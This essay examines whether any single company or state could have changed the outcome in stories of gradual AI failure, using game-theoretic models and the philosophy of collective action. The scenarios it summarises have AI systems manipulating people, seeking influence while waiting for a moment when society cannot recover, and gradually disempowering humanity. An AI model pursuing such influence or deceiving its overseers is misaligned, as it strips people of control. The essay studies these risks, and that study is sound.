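# Whether any single actor could have chosen otherwise under competition in stories of gradual AI failure

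## Three stories in which human control slips away without a decisive moment

A gradual failure story is an account of AI catastrophe in which humans lose control of the future through many small steps, with no single decisive event. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI wrote such stories partly in reaction to an older story, in which one AI system suddenly surpasses the people who built it and seizes power. The older story contains an obvious fateful decision, because some laboratory has to build the system and switch it on. Gradual failure instead involves thousands of ordinary decisions by firms and governments, which give AI systems tasks and then let them make decisions as well. They delegate because they benefit from it, and because they would lose ground to competitors if they declined.

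Unilateral restraint is when one large company or country sees that human control is slipping away and stops, although its rivals have agreed to nothing. It loses some profit, market share, growth or security by stopping (the competitive penalty). Stopping may also achieve nothing, because a rival can do whatever the restrained actor declined to do and bring about the same outcome (replacement). So it is an open question whether any single company or country in such a story could have changed the outcome, or whether only a group acting together could. Three stories, from 2019, 2021 and 2025, have framed that question. Each includes a short claim about what happens to those who hold back, and the claims differ slightly.

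### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), begins *What failure looks like* (2019) by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, police can count reported crimes far more easily than crimes they prevented. Machine learning can search huge numbers of possible actions for those that score well, so it makes people much better at reaching measurable goals but helps much less with the rest.

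People give AI systems measurable proxies for what they care about. Pursuing these proxies works well for a while, but eventually it no longer serves people's real aims. Companies pursue profit, at first by serving customers and later mostly by manipulating them, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints and increase the public's sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures and coercing citizens. Investors still own shares in ever more profitable firms, but when they try to use the money to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.

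People notice some of this, and at first they can fix it with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. As the system grows more complex, the problems get harder to fix, until fixing them also requires machines that use trial and error to pursue a measurable target. Eventually, millions of automated optimisers work against large attempts at reform. Christiano thinks people may never reach a consensus that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while and can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

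Christiano discusses holding back in one sentence. He writes that some states may really brake, but "they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", and that appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals the whole system is optimising for. A braking country would presumably also look like a failure to its own citizens. He gives no figures and does not discuss a firm that holds back.

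Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, explained some of the missing mechanism. Companies want profit and politicians want re-election. An actor that understands the danger of proxies and refuses to use AI will do worse on those short-term objectives and lose influence to competitors or at the polls. Clarke's example is a police chief who realises that the department's prediction software is producing perverse results. The chief could drop it, but reported crime would probably go up and the chief's career would suffer. Clarke calls this a collective action problem and compares it to Māori trade with the British. Each Māori chief needed guns and traded to get them, and the Māori as a whole lost much of their control over their own future.

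Competition is one of five mechanisms on Clarke's list, along with lobbying by those who profit, genuine doubt about whether the situation is bad, society's dependence on the systems, and opposition from the systems themselves. In a comment on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said he expected dependence and opposition to matter more than competition. If Shah is right, a firm or state freed from competition could still be unable to change course.

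The second half of Christiano's post has a more violent ending. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave usefully as long as doing so gains them more influence. They stop once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. This dramatic moment comes after the handover, when little remains to decide. The protection Christiano sees is a large and explicit effort to depend less on such machines, which he warns might be very expensive.

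Christiano said more about stopping in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, AI systems run factories, pick investments and design drones, and the first priority of American policy is to keep the boom going as fast as China's, because a lag of even a few years might make the country irrelevant. People feel that they are on a train moving too fast to jump off. They still understand enough to shut everything down, but a country doing so alone would mean "resigning yourself to military irrelevance", and AI systems can forecast well what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not. States sign treaties against the worst offences, and regulators act once stray drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, but only when the measures barely reduce competitiveness. He describes this as a story in which society handles AI more competently than he expects.

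### The production web

A similar story by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had appeared shortly before and prompted Christiano to publish his own. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies. "Multipolar" means that the story has many powerful actors and no single dominant one.

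In the first version of the story, 1a, competing technology companies sell tools that read a firm's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can do nearly all of their job. Firms that do not heavily automate their decision-making begin to fall behind, so every firm comes under pressure to automate. The most automated firms close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Before long, a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing can keep operating without any outside input. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

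Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, because the companies have switched to digital currencies and leave no useful records. Nobody can bring a legal case either, because American competition law is based on harm to consumers, who now have abundant, cheap goods. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to stop. The companies use up or ruin resources that machines do not need, starting with farmland and drinking water and finally oxygen.

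Critch then retells the story with the details changed. In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers automate theirs, and the ending is the same. He wants to show a robust agent-agnostic process, his term for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

Version 1c matters most for the question of restraint, because in it governments try to regulate the companies. They demand regular, detailed reports from the companies and their banks on what they spend, why, and how society will benefit. Some countries then adopt looser rules to attract production web companies, and their output, export revenues and living standards rise rapidly. Countries with stricter rules "end up loosening their regulatory stance, or fall behind in significance". Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments do nothing, because the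 only way they can find to do it is a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

Critch came back to the story two years later with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the large-scale harms of AI by accountability. They ask first whether a unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for the technology. If no such group exists, the harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility". If one does, four further questions separate the remaining types:

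- the technology had a bigger effect than its creators expected;
- it had a worse effect than they expected;
- they foresaw the harm and went ahead with indifference;
- criminals used it as a weapon, or states did.

The production web is their main illustration of diffused responsibility. They also give a real example, the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

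In the 2023 version, some firms hold back from full automation on principle, believing that human workers must remain integral. They quickly fall behind because they cannot match the prices of automated competitors. Eventually almost every company automates fully or shuts down. The characters can hardly perceive the turning point at which the production web goes from helpful to harmful. The change is so gradual that collective action is hard to start before the change becomes irreversible.

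Critch and Russell summarize the story in four steps. AI spread while it helped its users. Institutions gradually handed over control, both to work faster internally and because automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies. Humans could not agree on when to slow down, or by how much. Once the loop had closed, the companies had no commercial reason to protect people. The preference for automated partners means that a firm with human managers loses suppliers and deals as well as customers. Critch and Russell see a similar problem with laws. Unless other jurisdictions adopt privacy rules like those of the European Union and California, the rules may determine only where harmful algorithms operate, with one jurisdiction replacing another much as one firm replaces another.

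*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains a harsher version, in which robots become commonplace from 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. The world abandons agriculture because covering the land with solar panels is more profitable, and most remaining humans starve within a few years. Nobody in the story intends to kill anyone. Restraint hardly comes up, except that middle-class professionals increasingly need to own a robot to keep up. Some states ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent robots as a form of slavery, but this further reduces human control over the machines.

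### Systems that stop needing people

Christiano and Critch both assume that economies and governments already serve people reasonably well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these systems do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because they cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security services, and they can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to need their citizens less and to be less accountable to them.

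AI could remove the need for people altogether. If machines do the work, generate the profits that governments tax, and do the army's fighting, governments and markets will have much less reason to look after people, who will also lose the leverage to demand it.

Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures on firms. AI systems will probably make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, so a company that keeps strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must meet minimum wages and safety standards and pay social contributions, and few equivalent costs apply to AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes that replacement more likely.

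States face three pressures to give AI systems more power in this account. The first is geopolitical competition, because a country that relies on humans for defense, economic development or regulation may end up weaker than one that relies more on AI. The other two are administrative efficiency and control. AI systems can handle more information than officials can, and they do not take bribes, build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. A government with no foreign rival would still have both of these reasons to use AI, just as a firm with no competitors would still save on payroll taxes. Some of the pressure in this account would therefore remain even under a perfect truce among competitors, which is not true of the production web as Critch describes it.

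Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Later in the paper, they consider countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their institutions answerable to people. The most powerful economies might then belong to the states whose populations have the least say. This is a milder claim than displacement, because the abstaining country still exists, perhaps with its institutions intact, but has lost international influence. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI influence would need international coordination and would probably serve only as stopgaps, partly because pressure on one system, such as the economy, also weakens the others that might restrain it.

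In these stories, each AI system can do what its owner asked, without plotting against anyone, while the economy or the state drifts away from human interests. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its human competitors. The firm experiences this as success, not disempowerment, so its competitors copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of this is. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI might help people solve the problem and that systems which are not scheming may be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

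### Who pays for holding back

Kulveit and colleagues present their scenario as matching the one in Critch and Russell. All three stories are very similar, but they differ in important ways in how they treat restraint.

| | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the penalty | States that brake | Firms that automate less; countries with strict rules | Firms, states and other decision-makers that keep humans in charge |
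| Who imposes it | Other states, through growth and arms | Faster and cheaper firms; countries with looser rules | Competing firms and rival states |
| Pace | "Slow-rolling" in 2019; about 3 years in the 2021 story, which he finds a bit fast (his own guess for the real world is 3 to 30) | A few years to replace the workers; the rest has no dates | Incremental, with no timetable |
| Are the AI systems misaligned? | Yes, they pursue proxies | Yes, their real objectives are opaque and drift from human welfare | Not necessarily |

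Christiano presents his problems as what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, that is, to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. A worried firm or state in his story can therefore work on the technical problem as well as hold back, and if the solution is easy to adopt, rivals have little reason to refuse it. For Kulveit and colleagues, aligning individual systems is not enough. Well-behaved AI might even speed up the handover of control, since people delegate more readily to systems they trust. The remaining options are restraint or some change in the rules for everybody.

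The source of the penalty also matters. When a firm suffers because its domestic competitors automate, a government can in principle impose the same rules on all of them. States have no such authority above them, so the braking country in Christiano's story and the strict regulator in Critch's version 1c can only appeal to other governments.

The stories are also less precise about timing than the argument needs. States fall behind "rapidly" in Christiano, principled firms "quickly" in Critch and Russell, and resisters disappear "eventually" in Kulveit and colleagues. These words describe very different situations. A company that will lose its market in fifteen years has time to lobby, publish what it knows or bargain with its rivals, while one that will lose it by next spring has almost none. Because the stories are scenarios, they assume a penalty and a rival who always steps in, without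 quantifying the first or demonstrating the second.

The people in these stories make choices all the time. Managers buy the software, boards follow its advice and ministers relax the rules to bring in investment. Critch offers two explanations of the result, which he considers compatible. In one, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none the main one. In the other, competitive pressure produced processes that gradually excluded humans from control and then from existence. He also recalls an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. Alexander's answer is "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, which in effect means nobody in particular. Somebody still signed each contract and repealed each rule, but if rivals replace everyone who resists, it is unclear whether those people were really choosing.

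## What it means to say an actor could have chosen otherwise

The production web contains firms that do choose otherwise, namely those that refuse on principle to automate fully and go under. They plainly had a choice, because they made it, and yet it is hard to say that they could have prevented anything. The phrase "could have chosen otherwise" runs together four questions:

1. Was holding back open to the actor at all?
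2. Could the actor have survived the cost?
3. Would its restraint have changed the outcome, given what the others did?
4. Could a group have done what none of its members could do alone?

For the principled firms, the answers to the first three questions are yes, no and no. Critch and Russell leave the last one open. The states that brake in Christiano's story also had the option, but they probably survive, poorer and weaker than before.

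It is usually easy to tell whether an actor could have shown restraint, as long as one specifies the actor and the date. In the production web story, a board can decline to buy the software in the early years but no longer can by the end. A chief executive may also lack an option that the company has, if the shareholders would appoint somebody else.

Whether an actor could have chosen otherwise is a separate question from whether it could have survived doing so. The philosopher Felix Pinkert, in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015), imagines two factories facing each other across a river, one owned by Ann and the other by Ben. Each employs 100 workers, and a fishing community of 100 people lives downstream. The waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish. If only one owner switches to clean production, the other undercuts them and puts them out of business.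 So 200 people keep their livelihoods if both factories pollute, 300 if both produce cleanly, and 100 if only one does. Ann can switch to clean production at any time, but she can keep her factory only if Ben switches too. If she switches alone, she loses her business and the fish still die.

The cost to a firm of holding back need not match the effect on the outcome. A very rich firm could afford to hold back for decades and achieve nothing, and a small firm could delay a dangerous product long enough to matter before going bankrupt.

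Pinkert adds that Ben cannot save the fishing community only if Ann would keep polluting after he stopped. If she would follow his example, he can save it by himself, although he owns just one of the two factories. So to know whether an actor could have changed the outcome, we need to know how its rivals would have responded, as well as what they were doing at the time.

### What a group can force

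In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, the logician Marc Pauly made the question about groups precise by introducing coalition logic. In this logic, a group of players is "effective" for a set of outcomes if its members have some combination of actions that guarantees a result in that set, whatever everyone outside the group does. This is a demanding notion of power, because luck and other people's goodwill do not count.

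The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes voting under the Treaty of Rome, which set up the European Economic Community with six members. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 votes. No country could secure or rule out any result alone, but France, Germany and Italy together could decide every result. Luxembourg's vote on these proposals never mattered, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so a losing total was at most 10 and Luxembourg could only raise it to 11.

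Suppose the six are voting on a budget for border protection. France, Belgium and Luxembourg vote for 5 million, Germany for 1 million, and Italy and the Netherlands for 10 million. No figure gets the 12 votes needed, so there is no agreement, which is the result every country likes least. If Italy alone switched to 5 million, that figure would still have only 11 votes. No country can bring about an agreement by switching alone, but Italy and the Netherlands could do so by both switching to 5 million. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. It is outside the core, which is the set of outcomes that no group is both able and willing to leave.

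A player that cannot bring something about may still be able to prevent it. *Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) distinguishes such players from those with "full inability", who can do neither. A voter with a veto cannot pass a bill alone but can block it, while an ordinary voter can do neither. In matching pennies, a game where two players each show one side of a coin, neither player can guarantee a match or a mismatch, but together they can produce either. Similarly, a firm that cannot preserve human control alone might be able to cause everyone to lose it, or might be able to do neither.

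Pivotality is weaker than this kind of power and depends more on chance. A pivotal actor changes the outcome given what the others actually do, but may be unable to guarantee any outcome. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) gives the example of a butcher who orders another crate of chickens for every 25 he sells. Whether a customer is pivotal depends on how many people buy. If exactly 25 customers buy a chicken on some day, every one of them is pivotal, because without any one of them the butcher would not have ordered the crate. If 67 customers buy one, nobody is pivotal, since 66 sales would also have led to two crates. Even the customer who made the fiftieth purchase changed nothing, because the next customer would have made it instead.

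Kagan also rejects giving each member of a group an equal share of the result. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Crediting the fifth person with five lives would wrongly justify that person in staying instead of going to save someone else who will otherwise die. So even if each of ten firms contributed a tenth of some disaster, we can't infer from that whether any one of them could have prevented it.

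### Ten firms

In this example, ten firms each decide whether to hold back from delegating to AI. Holding back always costs a firm 3. The table gives four versions, which differ in what holding back achieves. In the table, *k* is the total number of firms that hold back, and an outcome is stable if no firm would gain by changing its own choice.

| What restraint achieves | Payoff for holding back | Payoff for not holding back | Stable outcomes |
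|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Each firm's restraint is worth 1 to every firm | *k* − 3 | *k* | Nobody holds back |
| (b) Human control, worth 10 to each firm, survives if at least eight hold back | 7 if *k* is 8 or more, otherwise −3 | 10 if *k* is 8 or more, otherwise 0 | Nobody holds back; exactly eight do |
| (c) Human control, worth 10 to each firm, survives only if all ten hold back | 7 if *k* is 10, otherwise −3 | 0 | Nobody holds back; all ten do |
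| (d) A rival takes over whatever the restrained firm gives up | −3 | 0 | Nobody holds back |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that holds back alone nets −2, while ten firms holding back together net 7 each. Whatever the other nine do, a firm is better off by 2 if it does not hold back, so not holding back is the dominant choice. A firm that does this is not making a mistake. Rabinowicz (2016) explains that Parfit did not think such cases refute self-interest as an account of what is rational for an individual, even though everyone does worse when everyone follows it.

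A single actor in a prisoner's dilemma can make a difference. If the lone firm holds back, it gives up 3, and each of the ten firms, itself included, gains 1, for a total of 10. The firm can change the outcome and improve it, but it has no selfish reason to do so, because nine tenths of the benefit goes to its competitors.

When human control depends on eight of the ten firms holding back, a single firm has Wang's full inability. It cannot save human control alone, and it cannot destroy it alone either, because the other nine could still supply the eight. (Three firms could destroy it together by refusing.) If no other firm holds back, a firm that does so loses 3 and gains nothing, so none of them does. If exactly eight hold back, each nets 7 and would fall to 0 by quitting, because control would be lost. Each of the eight is therefore pivotal and continues to hold back, while the other two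 get 10 and have no reason to join. Both outcomes are stable, and whether a firm is pivotal depends on which one it is in, even though its options and preferences are the same in both.

There are 45 ways to choose the eight firms that hold back, and every firm would rather be one of the two that don't. If nine or ten hold back, one of them can gain 3 by no longer doing so.

That temptation disappears when keeping human control requires all ten firms to hold back. If one leaves, everyone loses control, so no firm can get a payoff above 7, and each will willingly hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. This is an assurance game, in which a single firm can cause the loss of human control but can't prevent it alone.

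In the replacement version, whatever one firm gives up, another takes over. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption and takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is considering a job in chemical weapons research, which he thinks nobody should do. If he turns it down, another scientist will do equivalent work, so his choice has no effect on the world, even though the work itself may have a huge one. Reasoning about probabilities helps in the butcher case but not here, because somebody is certain to take the job. Venkatesh finds the same pattern in the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher one. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) concludes that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway, there is no point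 in trying to cooperate with them.

In practice, though, others often replace only part of what an actor gives up. Venkatesh thinks that cutting one's carbon emissions by a tonne probably cuts the world's emissions by less than a tonne, partly because other buyers burn some of the fuel. Likewise, if rivals in the ten-firm prisoner's dilemma make up half of what a firm gives up, its restraint is worth 0.5 to each firm, or 5 in total, which still exceeds the cost of 3. The total benefit falls to 3 only when rivals make up 70%. Showing that restraint was pointless therefore requires showing how much a rival would have done, not just that one would have stepped in.

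Whether firms could have chosen restraint also depends on who their rivals are. If a restrained firm would lose business only to the other nine, all ten can agree to hold back without losing that business, though no firm could do so alone. If an eleventh firm abroad could take the business, the agreement has to include that firm or somehow keep it out of the market.

### Whether gradual failure has thresholds

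Gradual failure stories have no decisive moment, but versions with a sharp threshold may still fit them if an argument by Kagan applies. He imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by seemingly too little for the victim to notice. The victim feels nothing with no switches on and is in agony with all of them on. Kagan asks whether the victim would say he is in pain at each stage. If no single switch made a perceptible difference, he would have to keep answering "no" even after the thousandth, which is absurd, so at least one switch must make a perceptible difference.

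The same argument applies to a thousand small acts of delegation. At the start, people could shut the systems down if they tried, and by the end they could not, so they must have lost that ability at some step, possibly without anyone knowing which one.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky disagrees with Kagan. Venkatesh reports her version of another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand desperately thirsty men. All the water together would relieve their suffering, but one pint adds only one drop for each man, and Nefsky denies that a drop could ever be what makes him better off. She thinks any thresholds here would be too vague for one drop to cross. Still, she does not conclude that pouring is pointless. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that a solution must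 start from how a single act can help bring about the result, and that other moral considerations can be added afterwards.

On Kagan's view, a firm in a gradual failure story has some chance of being pivotal, while on Nefsky's it may have none and still be helping. Kagan's view seems more useful for asking whether one actor could have changed the outcome, because the loss of human control, unlike thirst, can be put as a yes-or-no question. But Kagan's view doesn't help a firm much in practice if the chance is tiny and the competitive penalty is large.

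### Enforcement and shared expectations

People often call all of these situations coordination problems. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, defines coordination failures partly by the condition that each actor does better by defecting, which is the prisoner's dilemma, and argues that AI development is a severe case. He also includes bank runs, even though a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has little reason to withdraw. In the strict sense, a coordination problem has several stable outcomes and the difficulty is reaching the better one, so its remedies differ from those for a prisoner's dilemma. Only the two versions with a threshold for human control are coordination problems in this sense.

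In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 2 by breaking its word even if it is certain that the other nine will keep theirs, so trust alone can't sustain an agreement. Someone has to change the payoffs. A fine of slightly more than 2 would be enough, whether a government imposed it or the firms imposed it on each other. If the firms meet repeatedly, the threat of losing future cooperation can sometimes be enough too. An agreement can be worthwhile even if some firms stay out. If four firms hold back, each nets 1, even though the other six benefit without holding back. But each of the four would get 3 by leaving, so they need enforcement as much as ten would.

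When the agreement works only if all ten firms hold back, nobody needs a fine, because no firm wants to cheat while the agreement is working. A firm risks 3 to gain 10, so holding back is worthwhile if the chance that all nine others will do the same is above 30%. If the firm treats the others as independent, it must consider each about 87% likely to hold back for the combined chance to reach 30%. If one firm were widely known to be unreliable, the other nine would give up, even if all of them wanted the agreement to succeed.

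When eight are enough, even general trust does not work very well. Holding back isn't worthwhile for a firm that trusts its rivals so little that it expects the effort to fail, or so much that it expects the effort to succeed without its help. If the firm again judges the others independently, holding back is worthwhile only if it thinks each of them has between about a 75% and 80% chance of doing the same. The firms would do much better with a list naming the eight that should hold back. Each firm on the list would know that the other seven are counting on it and that the effort fails if it drops out.

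Suppose a firm in this version knows nothing about its rivals and considers every number of restrained rivals, from zero to nine, equally likely. The chance that exactly seven hold back, which would make the firm pivotal, is one in ten. Its restraint then brings each firm an expected benefit of 1, and it gives up 3 by holding back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. So firms that know too little about one another can behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when they are not. By Kagan's reasoning, someone who cared about all ten firms equally should still hold back, since the expected benefit is 10 in total. A firm that cares only about itself should not hold back, since it would give up 3 for an expected benefit of 1.

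This also makes it harder to say what a group is able to do. By Pauly's definition, any eight firms have the power to save human control, even if they have never spoken to each other. Hawke objects in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that this definition implicitly assumes the members can communicate. He describes two generals on separate hills above an enemy fortress. Both know they are certain to win if they attack at the same time, but they cannot send messages and have not agreed on a time. They might win by luck, but Hawke denies that they are able to enforce victory.

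In one of Hawke's variations on the story, the generals can talk but will win only if they attack while the guard is changing, and neither knows when that is. In another, one general wrongly believes that her ally's army is incompetent and that she can win without it. Firms could fail in all three ways: they might have no safe channel for discussing restraint, they might not know how many of them have to hold back, or one might be convinced that it alone can be trusted to build the technology. Hawke adds that communication would probably not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, and the players would also need to be able to bind themselves to a common goal.

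"The group could have done it" may mean only that some combination of actions would have worked, or it may mean that the members were in a position to find that combination, believe in it and stick to it. The first claim is true in all three versions without replacement. The second depends on communication, knowledge and enforcement, which are not part of the payoffs.

### Proposing and joining an agreement

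If restraint has to come from eight or ten firms at once, no single firm has a choice about holding back alone. But agreements come about because particular people propose them, sign them, allow inspections and punish cheats, and a single actor can choose to do any of these things.

In Pinkert's two-factory example, if Ann and Ben can talk before they choose, they first face a "coordination choice" about how to use that ability. If each would produce cleanly when confident that the other will, the best thing either can do at that stage is to create this confidence. Pinkert also suggests a contract for dealers selling weapons to a warlord, under which a dealer who signs stops selling if a certain number of other dealers also sign.

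Suppose one of the ten firms drafts a conditional commitment of this sort, a contract that requires every signatory to hold back, but only once all ten have signed. In the assurance game, a firm risks nothing by signing. If any other firm refuses, the contract never takes effect, and the signer keeps its payoff of 0 instead of falling to −3. If all the others sign, signing raises its payoff from 0 to 7.

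The same contract also works in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as someone enforces it after the signing, when each firm could again gain 2 by cheating. Once nine firms have signed, the tenth can decide the outcome by signing or refusing, even though it could do little for itself by holding back alone. It can no longer argue that its rivals will carry on whatever it does, because they have promised to stop if it stops. The contract works less well when only eight firms are needed, since each would still prefer to let eight others sign.

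Proposing the contract is a separate act and may have its own downside. Suppose the staff time and awkward conversations reduce the proposer's payoff by 1. In the assurance game, a firm that expects nobody else to propose a contract should do so if it sees more than a one-in-seven chance that the other nine will sign. It would need about twice that confidence to hold back on its own and hope that they follow.

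Firms can sometimes do without the contract if they can see what the others have done. Suppose the ten firms in the assurance game decide one after another, and each can check what the earlier ones did. The last firm will hold back if the first nine have, because that gives it 7 instead of 0. The ninth firm can predict this, so it will hold back if the first eight have, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm. A first firm that stops and lets its rivals inspect it can therefore lead the other nine to hold back too. This works only if the inspections are reliable and every firm knows that the others value human control as much as it does. It does not work in the prisoner's dilemma, where the last firm gains 2 by carrying on no matter what the others have done. The ninth firm can predict this, so it has no reason to hold back either.

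Stopping can also signal a willingness to cooperate. Pinkert thinks the simplest way for a weapons dealer to show willingness to join a boycott is to withdraw from the market. The withdrawal does not reduce the supply, but it shows other dealers that a boycott would have at least one member. He admits this may do more harm than good if the others are not interested and the dealer's employees lose their jobs.

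Pinkert himself raises a serious objection to this in a footnote. Starting a discussion is also an action, and it has a downside. If each owner expects the other to reject any common plan, then the choice of whether to start talking has the same structure as the choice of whether to pollute, and both may rationally stay silent. The same could happen with inspections and penalties, since every firm would like someone else to pay for them. Agents might also be able to reach an agreement in principle but not before they must act, and Hawke has to assume that communication is instantaneous to set this case aside. A contract among the ten firms won't help if an eleventh will never sign and would replace whatever they give up.

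The same four questions therefore apply to proposing an agreement, and the answers can differ from those for holding back. Proposing an agreement usually harms an actor far less than unilateral restraint, so many more actors could survive it. Its effect depends on whether enough rivals would have agreed, and one cannot learn that from what happened to firms that held back alone. In the production web, for example, competitors would undercut a principled company that stopped by itself, but they might still have accepted a contract that bound everyone or no one.

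## The case that competition leaves no single actor an effective choice

On one view of gradual AI failure, every firm and state is free to hold back, but none of them can change the outcome by doing so. Nearly all of them keep delegating to AI because it benefits them whatever their rivals do. The few that refuse on principle lose ground, and rivals take over their business. If this is right, looking for the company that should have stopped is pointless, since only a change in the conditions they all face could have made a difference.

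The argument makes two claims. The first is that incentives make restraint rare, and the second is that restraint fails even when an actor tries it, because that actor is replaced. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of the formal work concerns incentives.

### Why it may not matter who takes part

Andrew Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process is the most general form of this view. His example, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person tries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. The people in front choose the path, but the group reaches the restaurant regardless of who leads.

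Critch suspects that on some routes to an AI catastrophe, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough to stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure around all such systems and companies. Similarly, when a group is walking to a restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade one person not to go.

He thinks that a process this robust must contain a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does when a room cools. In the production web, that mechanism is competition. A company that keeps slow human managers loses deals to faster companies, so the economy keeps automating even when some companies stop.

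This is why Critch can change the order of events without changing the ending. If managers automate their jobs first, human engineers become the slow part of the company, and the next firm to automate engineering gains an advantage. If engineers automate theirs first, management becomes the slow part. In one version companies abandon human-run banks for digital currencies, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up. People lose track of the money in both. Critch's argument depends only on human institutions falling behind eventually, not on how or when they do.

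Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and giving all the agents strong preferences against marginalising humans, and he thinks both are arguably necessary. But either remedy has to reach most of the participants.

### Structural risk

The AI governance scholars Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that policy focused too much on individuals. They object to sorting all AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to one person, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Their "structural perspective" assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow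 moving.

One of their examples is the First World War. According to a prominent but disputed account, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them.

Their other main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

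The Uber case shows how pressure leads to risk, but it does not show that individuals were powerless. If the engineers had left the brake on, the victim would probably have lived. Competition might still have produced a similar accident at another company, but supporting that claim requires evidence from the whole industry. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries, as the crash illustrates. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that changing one agent's behaviour is futile, rather than showing it. They claim only that coordinated change is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only effective one.

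### Competition between states

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, too, consider competition harder to restrain between states, which have no common authority above them. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries adopted them and put it at an operational disadvantage. This is a good example of competitive pressure, but it is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because on his account the United States would rather hold back as long as its adversaries do.

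Dafoe had argued more broadly in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that people can shape a technology locally and for a time, but that economic and military competition narrows the possibilities in the aggregate and over longer periods. A community can reject a profitable machine or a useful weapon, but over time the groups that adopt them tend to outgrow or defeat those that do not. So a historian who studies a single workshop and finds choice everywhere can be right, and so can one who studies whole centuries and finds very little.

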